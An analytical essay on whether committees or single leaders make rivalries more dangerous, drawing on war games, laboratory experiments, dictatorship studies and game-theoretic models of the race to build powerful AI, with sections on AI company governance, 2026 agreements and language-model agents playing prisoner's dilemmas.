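War games come closer to the setting of a real cabinet. The Hoover Institution describes the International Crisis Wargame Series, in which teams of four to six people play national security officials and write response plans for two imaginary crises. Researchers use the games to study how new technologies such as cyber weapons affect nuclear stability. Because the players work in teams, the games do not show whether one person would have responded differently.

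### Crises and voting rules

Kim and colleagues compared individuals with teams in a model of a crisis between two countries. One country has threatened the other, which must resist or give in. The threatened country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. If it resists, its opponent must fight or back down. The threatened country wins a fight if it is strong and loses if it is weak, so it is bluffing if it resists when weak.

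Suppose a country is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it gives way, it loses 10 points to its opponent. If the two fight, the winner gains 30 and the loser loses 30. A strong country should always resist. According to standard game theory, a weak one should bluff by resisting half the time, and its opponent should fight half the time it meets resistance. A weak country that bluffs then expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −10 points, the same as if it gives way. Two-thirds of the countries that resist are strong, so the opponent expects ⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 30 = −10 points from fighting, the same as from backing down.

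In the experiment, each side was either one person or a team of five who voted without discussion. Some teams decided by majority. Others fought unless all five members voted against it. The two rules produced significantly different outcomes, and simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. If each member independently has a 30% chance of voting to fight, the chance that the team fights is:

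| Rule | Chance that the team fights |
|---|---|
| **One person decides** | 30% |
| **Majority of five** | 16% |
| **Fight unless all five vote against it** | 83% |
| **Fight only if all five vote for it** | 0.2% |

Kim and colleagues did not test the last rule. In a real contest, the percentages would also change as members adjusted to their opponents' behavior. Even so, the same five people can be much more or much less warlike than one of them alone, depending on which decision needs everyone's consent.

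Teams chose the better option, given how their opponents played, more often than individuals did. But the outcomes of their games were no closer to the standard prediction. That prediction fitted so poorly that assuming weak countries and their opponents chose at random would have been more accurate. The experiment therefore suggests that teams judge their own interests better, but not that they handle a crisis more safely.

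Voting can also reverse the usual result in a prisoner's dilemma. An experiment by Kim and Palfrey, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared individuals with teams of five that voted by majority, sometimes after a poll or a chat. Teams cooperated more than individuals when the incentive to defect was fairly weak.

This may be because a majority vote strengthens whichever view is already more common. If each of five members has a 30% chance of preferring defection, the team defects 16% of the time; with a 70% chance, it defects 84% of the time. This holds only if members vote as they first intended. In the groups that Morgan and Tindale studied, a lone advocate of defection could often change the others' votes.

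### Dictators, juntas and party leaderships

The history of dictatorships allows a comparison with real stakes, because some dictators rule alone while others depend on colleagues who can remove them. If groups of rulers were more competitive than single rulers, states with collective leadership should start more conflicts.

Weeks found nearly the reverse in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), a statistical comparison of which governments start military disputes. It classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether the regime is civilian or military:

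| | Insiders can punish the leader | Insiders cannot punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine, such as a party leadership | Boss |
| **Military** | Junta | Strongman |

Strongmen were the most likely to start disputes. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

Weeks explains the pattern by insiders' preferences and their power over the leader. Civilian insiders tend to be sceptical of military force, so a leader who depends on them has reason to avoid a risky war. Officers are readier to use force, so a junta restrains its leader less. A personal ruler has no such insiders to fear, and people who become personal rulers tend to be readier than others to use force.

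Other researchers agree that dictatorships differ greatly, but disagree about which difference matters most. Lai and Slater (2006) and Debs and Goemans (2010) also found that military autocracies were more likely than civilian ones to use force. Peceny and Butler (2004) instead held personal rule mostly responsible.

Later work supports a distinction between types of military rule. Strongmen whom other officers cannot restrain have started more international wars than either civilian dictators or military regimes in which a group of senior officers limits the ruler. These strongmen may have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination if they lose office. Among 38 interstate conflicts that began between 1946 and 2007, personal dictatorships also started more than military regimes did. That list is short, however, and the raw count does not account for how many regimes of each type existed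 or how long they lasted.

These findings do not contradict the laboratory results, because they compare whole regimes, which can differ in more than how decisions are made. In particular, leaders are not randomly assigned to rule alone or collectively, as participants in an experiment are to decide alone or together. Suppose collective rule raises any leader's chance of starting a conflict within ten years by 10 percentage points. If the leaders of collective regimes would have had a 20% chance when ruling alone, and the people who become personal rulers have a 45% chance, then 30% of collective regimes would start a conflict in that time, compared with 45% of personal regimes, even though collective rule made each leader more likely to start one.

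Failure also has different consequences outside the laboratory. In experiments, a student who defects and provokes retaliation loses a few credits but stays in the group, and fellow members can press for defection at little risk to themselves. A leader who loses a war may lose office, and insiders such as party officials may lose their positions too, which gives them reason to press for caution.

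Starting a military dispute also differs from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. It can resemble a game of chicken if both sides dread a war, or the button game if each side fears a first strike. Groups were not consistently more aggressive than individuals in either game.

### Inferences that fit both kinds of evidence

The number of people who make a government's decisions poorly predicts how aggressive it will be. Juntas and party leaderships both decide collectively, but they differ in their readiness to use force. Laboratory groups can be more or less competitive than individuals, depending on the game, their experience and the voting rule.

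The wishes of the people a decision-maker answers to are a better guide. In the 2015 accountability experiment, these people were teammates who seemed to want defection. In the civilian regimes where Weeks found restraint, they were insiders wary of war. Accountability can therefore make a leader more or less aggressive.

Giving a leader fewer people to answer to is safe only if the leader is already inclined to show restraint. The guilt-prone leaders studied by Pinter and colleagues competed less when they did not have to answer to their group. But the researchers assigned the role of leader, while personal rulers usually win power in a struggle that may favour ruthless people.

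Advice alone probably does not provide that restraint. Personal dictators have advisers too, and Kertzer and colleagues found that discussing a decision did not reduce hawkish biases, with or without a leader in charge. The collective regimes that started fewer conflicts had insiders who did not want a war and could punish or remove the leader.

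## Which game rivals over powerful AI are playing

The discontinuity effect is best established in the prisoner's dilemma and has been weaker or absent in some other games. Its implications for rivals over powerful AI therefore depend on what each side would gain or lose by racing.

### Three possible games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race, which means moving faster at the expense of safety, or to proceed with care. Their choice could be a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before:

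| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 80 |
| **A races** | A 80, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Both greed and fear favour racing here, so groups that feel either motive more strongly than individuals should race more often.

Now suppose that winning a reckless race is worth only 50, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it has built. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone:

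| Stag hunt | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 50 |
| **A races** | A 50, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

A side that wants as many points as possible has no reason to race against a careful rival. It may still race out of fear, because taking care against a racer earns only 20 points, while racing earns 40. If q is the probability that B takes care, A does better by taking care when 60q + 20(1 − q) > 50q + 40(1 − q), which means q is above two-thirds. An individual who put q at 80% would take care, while a more suspicious group that put it at 60% would race.

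In chicken, a double race is the worst outcome for both sides:

| Chicken | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 80 |
| **A races** | A 80, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

Here A does better by racing only when q is above one half, so greater fear of a reckless rival would make groups more careful, and only greed would give them a reason to race.

A strong enough wish to finish ahead turns both the stag hunt and chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side counts every point it leads by as w extra points, and every point it trails by as w points lost. In the stag hunt, racing against a careful rival is then worth 50 + 30w, which exceeds the 60 from both being careful when w is above one-third. In chicken, giving way to a racer is worth 20 − 60w, which is less than the 0 from a collision when w is above one-third. Groups that care more about winning could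 therefore face a prisoner's dilemma where individuals with the same material payoffs would not.

The same rivals may play different games over different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and adopting safe practices with the stag hunt.

### An early model of the race

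In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

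If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which creates an expected loss equal to the size of the cut divided by n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions as enmity and the number of rivals grow.

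With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows all capabilities** | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

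Knowing how close rivals are also tends to increase the danger. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while teams that know nothing about their rivals have less reason to. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Racing may encourage secrecy, which, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), makes it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks.

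A group's stronger wish to beat its rival would enter this model as enmity. When two teams know each other's capability and µ is 2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%. If the model is roughly right, even a moderate difference in how much teams care about winning could greatly change the chance of disaster.

Later researchers have found the 2013 model too narrow. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that it leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace its sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and allow a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's victory. In the 2013 model, someone always builds the AI, so no team can compare racing with everyone holding back.

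### The case for racing

Many people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect the winner to gain a lead that nobody can reverse. AGI is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view and argues against it. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who the owner is, and that some rival is racing or will.

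On these assumptions, they put the payoffs at 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both sides hold back, 2 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because a side that fell months behind might never catch up. Supporters of racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and speed up growth, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study.

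The risk of catastrophe may not deter a side that thinks this way. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first side to deploy AGI takes almost the whole prize if the system is safe, while a catastrophe harms both sides. Suppose side B will certainly deploy a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If side A deploys an equally dangerous system first, the risk is still 30%, but A, rather than B, has the 70% chance of winning the prize. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the same logic, in which states treat a shared risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business" because only the winner gains supremacy.

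This argument depends on B racing no matter what A does. If A's restraint might lead B to hold back too, racing could create a danger that neither side would otherwise face.

Firms may race for similar reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both overall speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms sometimes reduces the danger, which fits the usual result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

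A two-player model may understate how hard restraint is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have competed with the largest developers, but an agreement between two leaders would still have to hold if others tried to catch up.

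### The case for restraint out of self-interest

If a catastrophe would be bad enough, a side that cares only about itself should prefer shared restraint to winning. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how likely catastrophe has to be. A world where nobody builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has value 0, winning safely has value W, and catastrophe has value −D. If r is the chance that the winner loses control, racing against a side that holds back has an expected value of (1 − r)W − rD. This is negative, and so worse than shared restraint, when r is above W/(W + D).

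The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

A stag hunt still requires trust. Suppose W is 1, D is 9, r is 15%, and losing to a safe rival is worth −1. Racing alone is then worth −0.5, a mutual race −1.35, and holding back alone −2.2. A should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 63% chance that B will too. If a group trusts its rival less than an individual would, it could race even though it would prefer that nobody did.

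Abraham and colleagues reach a similar division in a different way. Their model has two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 100 points, being second is worth 40, and accelerating against a country at the baseline pace raises the chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 points, before counting the danger. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 18 points, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers the payoff by more, they face a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

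Chicken does not arise in this model because once one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by following. Abraham and colleagues note that relaxing this assumption would change the game. If the danger from the first racer lowered payoffs by less than 18 and the second racer's added danger lowered them by more than 18, each country would want to race alone but give way to a rival that was already racing. If each lowered payoffs by more than 18, taking care would be the better choice whatever the other country did. The game therefore depends on how much danger the first racer creates and how much the second adds, and nobody has measured either.

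Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons to avoid it. If a system would be powerful enough to overcome a nuclear state, that state would have a motive to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would threaten its developer too, and whoever did control it could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the rivalry as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

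Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear can still start a race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally disastrous, they will build it. If inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would hold back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect, and that rivals could easily spot the huge data centres such a project would need, at least with current methods.

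Roussel and colleagues add differences in strength between the rivals. They assume that pausing carries no risk of catastrophe and that racing carries a 15% risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers rather than any record of accidents. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, both states may pause, both may race, or they may face a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is more uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

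### Whether the race has a finish line

Both the case for racing and much of the case for restraint assume that someone can win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because an AI system might dominate rivals whose systems were many steps behind but not those only one step behind. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that AI advances will quickly turn into military dominance. They also cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up. A rival that is behind can train its systems on the outputs of the leader's systems, steal the leader's model, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

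The main reply is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it easier for the leader to lose control, and then nobody would have the advantage. They regard the question as open. Their answer gives a reason to fear the race, but a leader who kept control might still dominate.

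Because of these doubts, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They had already lowered the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a side with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Their case therefore depends more on their other argument, that restraint, diplomacy and perhaps deterrence can make the rival less likely to race.

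If no lead is decisive, the rivalry has no natural end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare it to economic growth, in which countries compete without racing to a finish line. A country that falls behind can catch up, and one that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to respond.

A race with one irreversible winner is more like a single match. It may last many rounds, but once someone wins, the loser cannot retaliate and neither side can apply what it has learned in another match. Abraham and colleagues model this by letting AGI arrive at random in any round and end the game. Suppose the danger in the earlier example costs 10. Let each country also earn 5 points in every round without AGI if both keep to the baseline pace, 3 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone. If either accelerates, both do so from then on:

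| Chance that a round passes without AGI | Keep to the baseline pace | Accelerate now |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 115 | 92 |
| **20%** | 71 | 76 |

The rewards of continued cooperation outweigh the advantage of accelerating first when AGI is probably far off, but not when it is probably close. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a related model in which developers need a certain number of rounds to win and can move faster by ignoring safety. In models of this kind, reciprocity supports safe behaviour if winning takes many rounds, but reckless developers prevail if it takes few.

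Teams often cooperated less than individuals in their first matches, and those matches are a better guide to a decisive race than later ones. In a longer competition, rivals have time to learn, as teams did in later matches, but they don't get the fresh start that a new opponent provides, so those who begin by racing may find it hard to stop.

The two sides' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. A government that expects a decisive winner will act as if it has only one match to play, even if its rival could catch up later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. A government can follow that advice without knowing in advance whether the race will have a decisive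 winner.

### People playing an AI race game

In the models, players calculate their best choice, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies online. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

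The players earned these amounts in each round, in a laboratory currency worth two pence a unit:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, and companies that tied shared them. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if all its choices were Unsafe, and half as high if half of them were.

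The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict their choices either. According to the regressions and test statistics, people chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, though one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. The researchers added that version later, so its participants were not part of the original comparison.

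The rules help explain why a 90% risk deterred people so little, because a player could profit from a little recklessness in every version. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe average 59 units each. A company that chooses Unsafe once against a rival that always chooses Safe earns 110.4 units with only a 10% risk of losing them, which averages about 99.

The rival's last choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Safe or Unsafe. In an analysis that accounted for the player's own last choice and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after it had chosen Safe. This resembles tit-for-tat and suggests that both recklessness and restraint can spread from one side to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the result is a correlation from an analysis they had not planned in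 advance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

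The experiment also left out the shared danger that the case for restraint depends on, since a setback harmed only the company that suffered it. And each company was played by one person, so the results do not show whether a group would have responded more harshly to a rival's Unsafe choice or been more tempted to choose Unsafe first.

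## How committees might change rivalry over powerful AI

Applying the discontinuity effect to rivals over powerful AI means extrapolating from students who played for small sums. None of the studies described so far tested this directly by giving the same AI contest to committees and to single decision-makers. Any conclusion about real committees therefore depends on who makes the decisions and on how closely their situation resembles the conditions that made laboratory groups more or less competitive.

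### Who decides

Two small groups share control of Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

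According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if a majority of the founders cannot agree on a position, their collective votes are split the same way as the public shareholders' votes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, but if one left, a three–three split would in effect leave the decision to investors. The founders lose control once there have been fewer than three of them for 90 days.

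One of the board's seven seats was vacant in October 2026, so the six directors could also split evenly. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the share offering. That meant Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needed the votes of only two other directors to prevail.

Employees also have a limited say. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, a board committee can object and put the question to a staff vote if the trust appoints one particular director or removes that director without alleging misconduct.

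OpenAI also makes decisions through boards. Its Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

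Two months earlier, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY had joined OpenAI's boards as the company considered selling shares to the public (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A safety researcher and a banker may have different ideas of what loyalty to the company requires.

The American and Chinese governments are harder to classify. The American president holds executive power alone but needs Congress for money and new laws. Xi Jinping heads a party leadership that deliberates in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far his colleagues could restrain him.

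### Which way each condition points

Joint decisions at AI companies may increase competition between them, at least early on, because laboratory groups competed most when their members had to agree on one choice. But those groups were made up of strangers who had to reach a consensus. A board that votes by majority may just strengthen the view most directors already hold, so its membership probably matters more than its size.

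A committee that is accountable to its own side is under pressure to do what that side wants. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter about pacing AI development, which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. A board that answers to such employees has a reason to show restraint.

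The letter may also correct a misjudgement like the one in the 2015 accountability experiment, where women overestimated how many of their teammates would defect. Directors who assume that their staff want to win whatever the consequences now have evidence against that assumption. But the signatories may not be typical of their colleagues, and employees who own shares also profit when their company gets ahead.

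In September 2026, the chief executives of some of the largest AI companies joined calls for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Once a chief executive has publicly supported a slowdown, a director can argue for caution without seeming disloyal.

Concern with winning suggests the opposite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This could express a wish to win or a fear of what another winner would do, and readers cannot distinguish the two from a public essay.

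Commercial rivalry adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. On the same reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A side in a stag hunt behaves this way when it wants mutual restraint but doubts that the others will cooperate.

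Unequal power probably makes the stronger side more willing to race, whether one person or a committee decides for it. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals looked smaller when power was unequal. If that holds for AI, replacing a single ruler with a committee would matter most when rivals are nearly equal in power, which is also when Roussel and colleagues expect racing to be most likely. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which would preserve an imbalance during the talks.

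Talking with a rival should help when all the decision-makers hear it and breaking a promise has consequences. Two presidents at a summit can speak to each other directly, but a chief executive who reaches an understanding with a competitor has to persuade directors who did not hear the conversation, much as a representative did in the standard experiment. Competition law also makes it harder for firms to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

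The case for committees is weaker between states, because laboratory teams improved mainly by starting better against new opponents, and states cannot swap their rivals for new ones. A new president, a change of trustees or a new generation of models might let both sides start again, but each would remember what the other had done.

### Locking in a race or an agreement

Committees may distrust their rivals more than individuals would and settle into a race neither side wants. They may also learn sooner that restraint benefits them, and keep agreements more reliably. Cooper and Kagel's data support both possibilities, because teams were slower than individuals to leave either mutual defection or mutual cooperation.

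The rates at which the outcome changed from one round to the next in their experiment give a rough forecast. Suppose two rivals play 20 more rounds, these rates stay constant, and every change leads straight from mutual restraint to a mutual race or back. The chance that both sides are showing restraint at the end is then:

| | Both began with restraint | Both began by racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 66% | 23% |
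| **Two individuals** | 63% | 47% |

The starting point matters far more for teams than for individuals. Teams do slightly better than individuals after a good start and much worse after a bad one. If the match never ended, teams would spend about 40% of their time in mutual restraint and individuals about 56%. In the actual experiment, teams overtook individuals because each new match gave them another opening move.

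The forecast is crude, since a change usually begins when one side moves alone, and the other may not follow. But it suggests that whether the optimists or the pessimists are right depends on which comes first, an agreement between committees or a race, because the committees' steadiness would prolong either one.

Committees also have little time to learn. Teams needed several matches to overtake individuals, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. A committee might get some of the practice it needs from war games, by playing the same crisis repeatedly and seeing how its early moves turn out. Nobody has tested whether lessons from such games would carry over to a real contest.

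### Two committees, two rulers, or one of each

In a prisoner's dilemma between newcomers, two single rulers should race least and two committees most, with a ruler facing a committee in between. Wildschut, Insko and Pinter found this order when they varied whether neither side, one side or both sides had to follow a majority vote. With experience, two committees might come to race less than two rulers. The economists matched teams only with teams and individuals only with individuals, so their results do not show how an experienced committee and an experienced ruler would treat each other.

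When a committee faces a single ruler, which of them races depends on where distrust comes from. In the stag hunt from the previous section, taking care is the better choice if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of doing the same. Suppose people expect restraint from a single ruler 80% of the time and from a committee 60% of the time. The committee then takes care and the ruler races. But if distrust comes from sitting on a committee, because members make each other more worried, the committee races and the ruler takes care. Winquist and Larson found evidence for both sources of distrust.

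Rivalry between a committee and a single ruler may be the most dangerous pairing if each side fears a first strike. In the button game, trios attacked a single person about twice as often as they attacked another trio, possibly because they expected a lone opponent to panic. A committee might similarly expect a ruler whom nobody can overrule to act suddenly, and so attack first.

A single ruler's successor may also abandon the ruler's promises, a weakness that a short experiment cannot capture. Suppose two rulers make an agreement, each has a 10% chance of leaving office in any year, and each successor has an even chance of abandoning it. The agreement then has only about a 36% chance of lasting ten years, even if neither original ruler breaks it. A committee that replaces one member at a time is less exposed to this risk, unless the new member changes the majority.

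### Three agreements made in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which use nearly identical words. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

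Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two leaders also confirmed plans to meet twice more that year, which gave each a reason to care how the other would react.

An incident channel between rival governments could reduce the damage from misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer system in the other, and the victim sees a 30% chance that this was deliberate. The responsible government calls to explain after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. A call then lowers the victim's estimate to about 13%, while silence raises it to 75%. If a more suspicious victim starts at 60%, a call lowers the estimate only to 33%. The channel is therefore less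 reassuring to distrustful leaders, and its existence makes it alarming when a government doesn't call.

The summit shows that rivals can agree to talk when they have to give up little to do so. The September announcement included no limit on what either side may build and no inspections. The summit is also weak evidence about committees, because each government negotiated through a single dominant leader and nobody knows what two committees would have agreed to.

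The second example involves two companies with boards. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies were also moving up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) reported on the announcement, which Fortune called a rare joint statement, in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

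Two committee-run rivals can evidently coordinate, but this was an easy case. Publishing a method of attack would have endangered each company's own customers, so neither had much to gain by defecting. Both were working closely with the same government, which could notice if either defected. Neither conceded anything in their competition to build better models, and they argued against slowing legitimate research because adversaries could make the same discoveries.

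The companies' remark that "American labs are not the only research labs" suggests another reason for their unity. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that people cooperate more with each other when they face a common rival. Cooperation between American companies may therefore result from their rivalry with Chinese ones. If so, it is poor evidence that either American company would cooperate with a Chinese one.

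In the third example, which involved more companies, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories of a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They accepted four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, while the White House considered making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

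Outside audits could make it easier for each company to believe the others are being careful. But a voluntary accord has no penalty for a company that races ahead, so it does little about greed. The signatures show that rivals will accept common rules when they do so together and in public, but not whether they will keep those rules when one of them sees a chance to take the lead.

### AI systems as advisers or members

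Boards and governments may come to rely on AI advisers, or let teams of AI agents act for them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, studied agents in rival teams. They drew on a theory that repeated interaction and intergroup rivalry reliably sustain human cooperation only when combined.

Six agents, all running on the same small language model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a tournament. In the first version, every agent played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three, played only the opposing team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played both teammates and opponents, and pursued both goals. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three models, and found these rates of cooperation:

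| | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No teams** | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| **Playing the rival team only** | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| **Playing teammates and the rival team** | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, as the theory predicts, but six of the 15 matches in that version were between teammates. Under the payoffs in the agents' instructions, teammates score the most for their team by cooperating. They add six points a round if both cooperate, five if one exploits the other, and two if both defect.

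Matches between teammates could account for the whole increase. If agents treated the rival team as they did in the second version, and all matches were equally long, Qwen3 would have to cooperate with teammates about 45% of the time and Phi4 about 90% to produce the combined rates. Tonini and Galke found that the increase came mainly from these matches.

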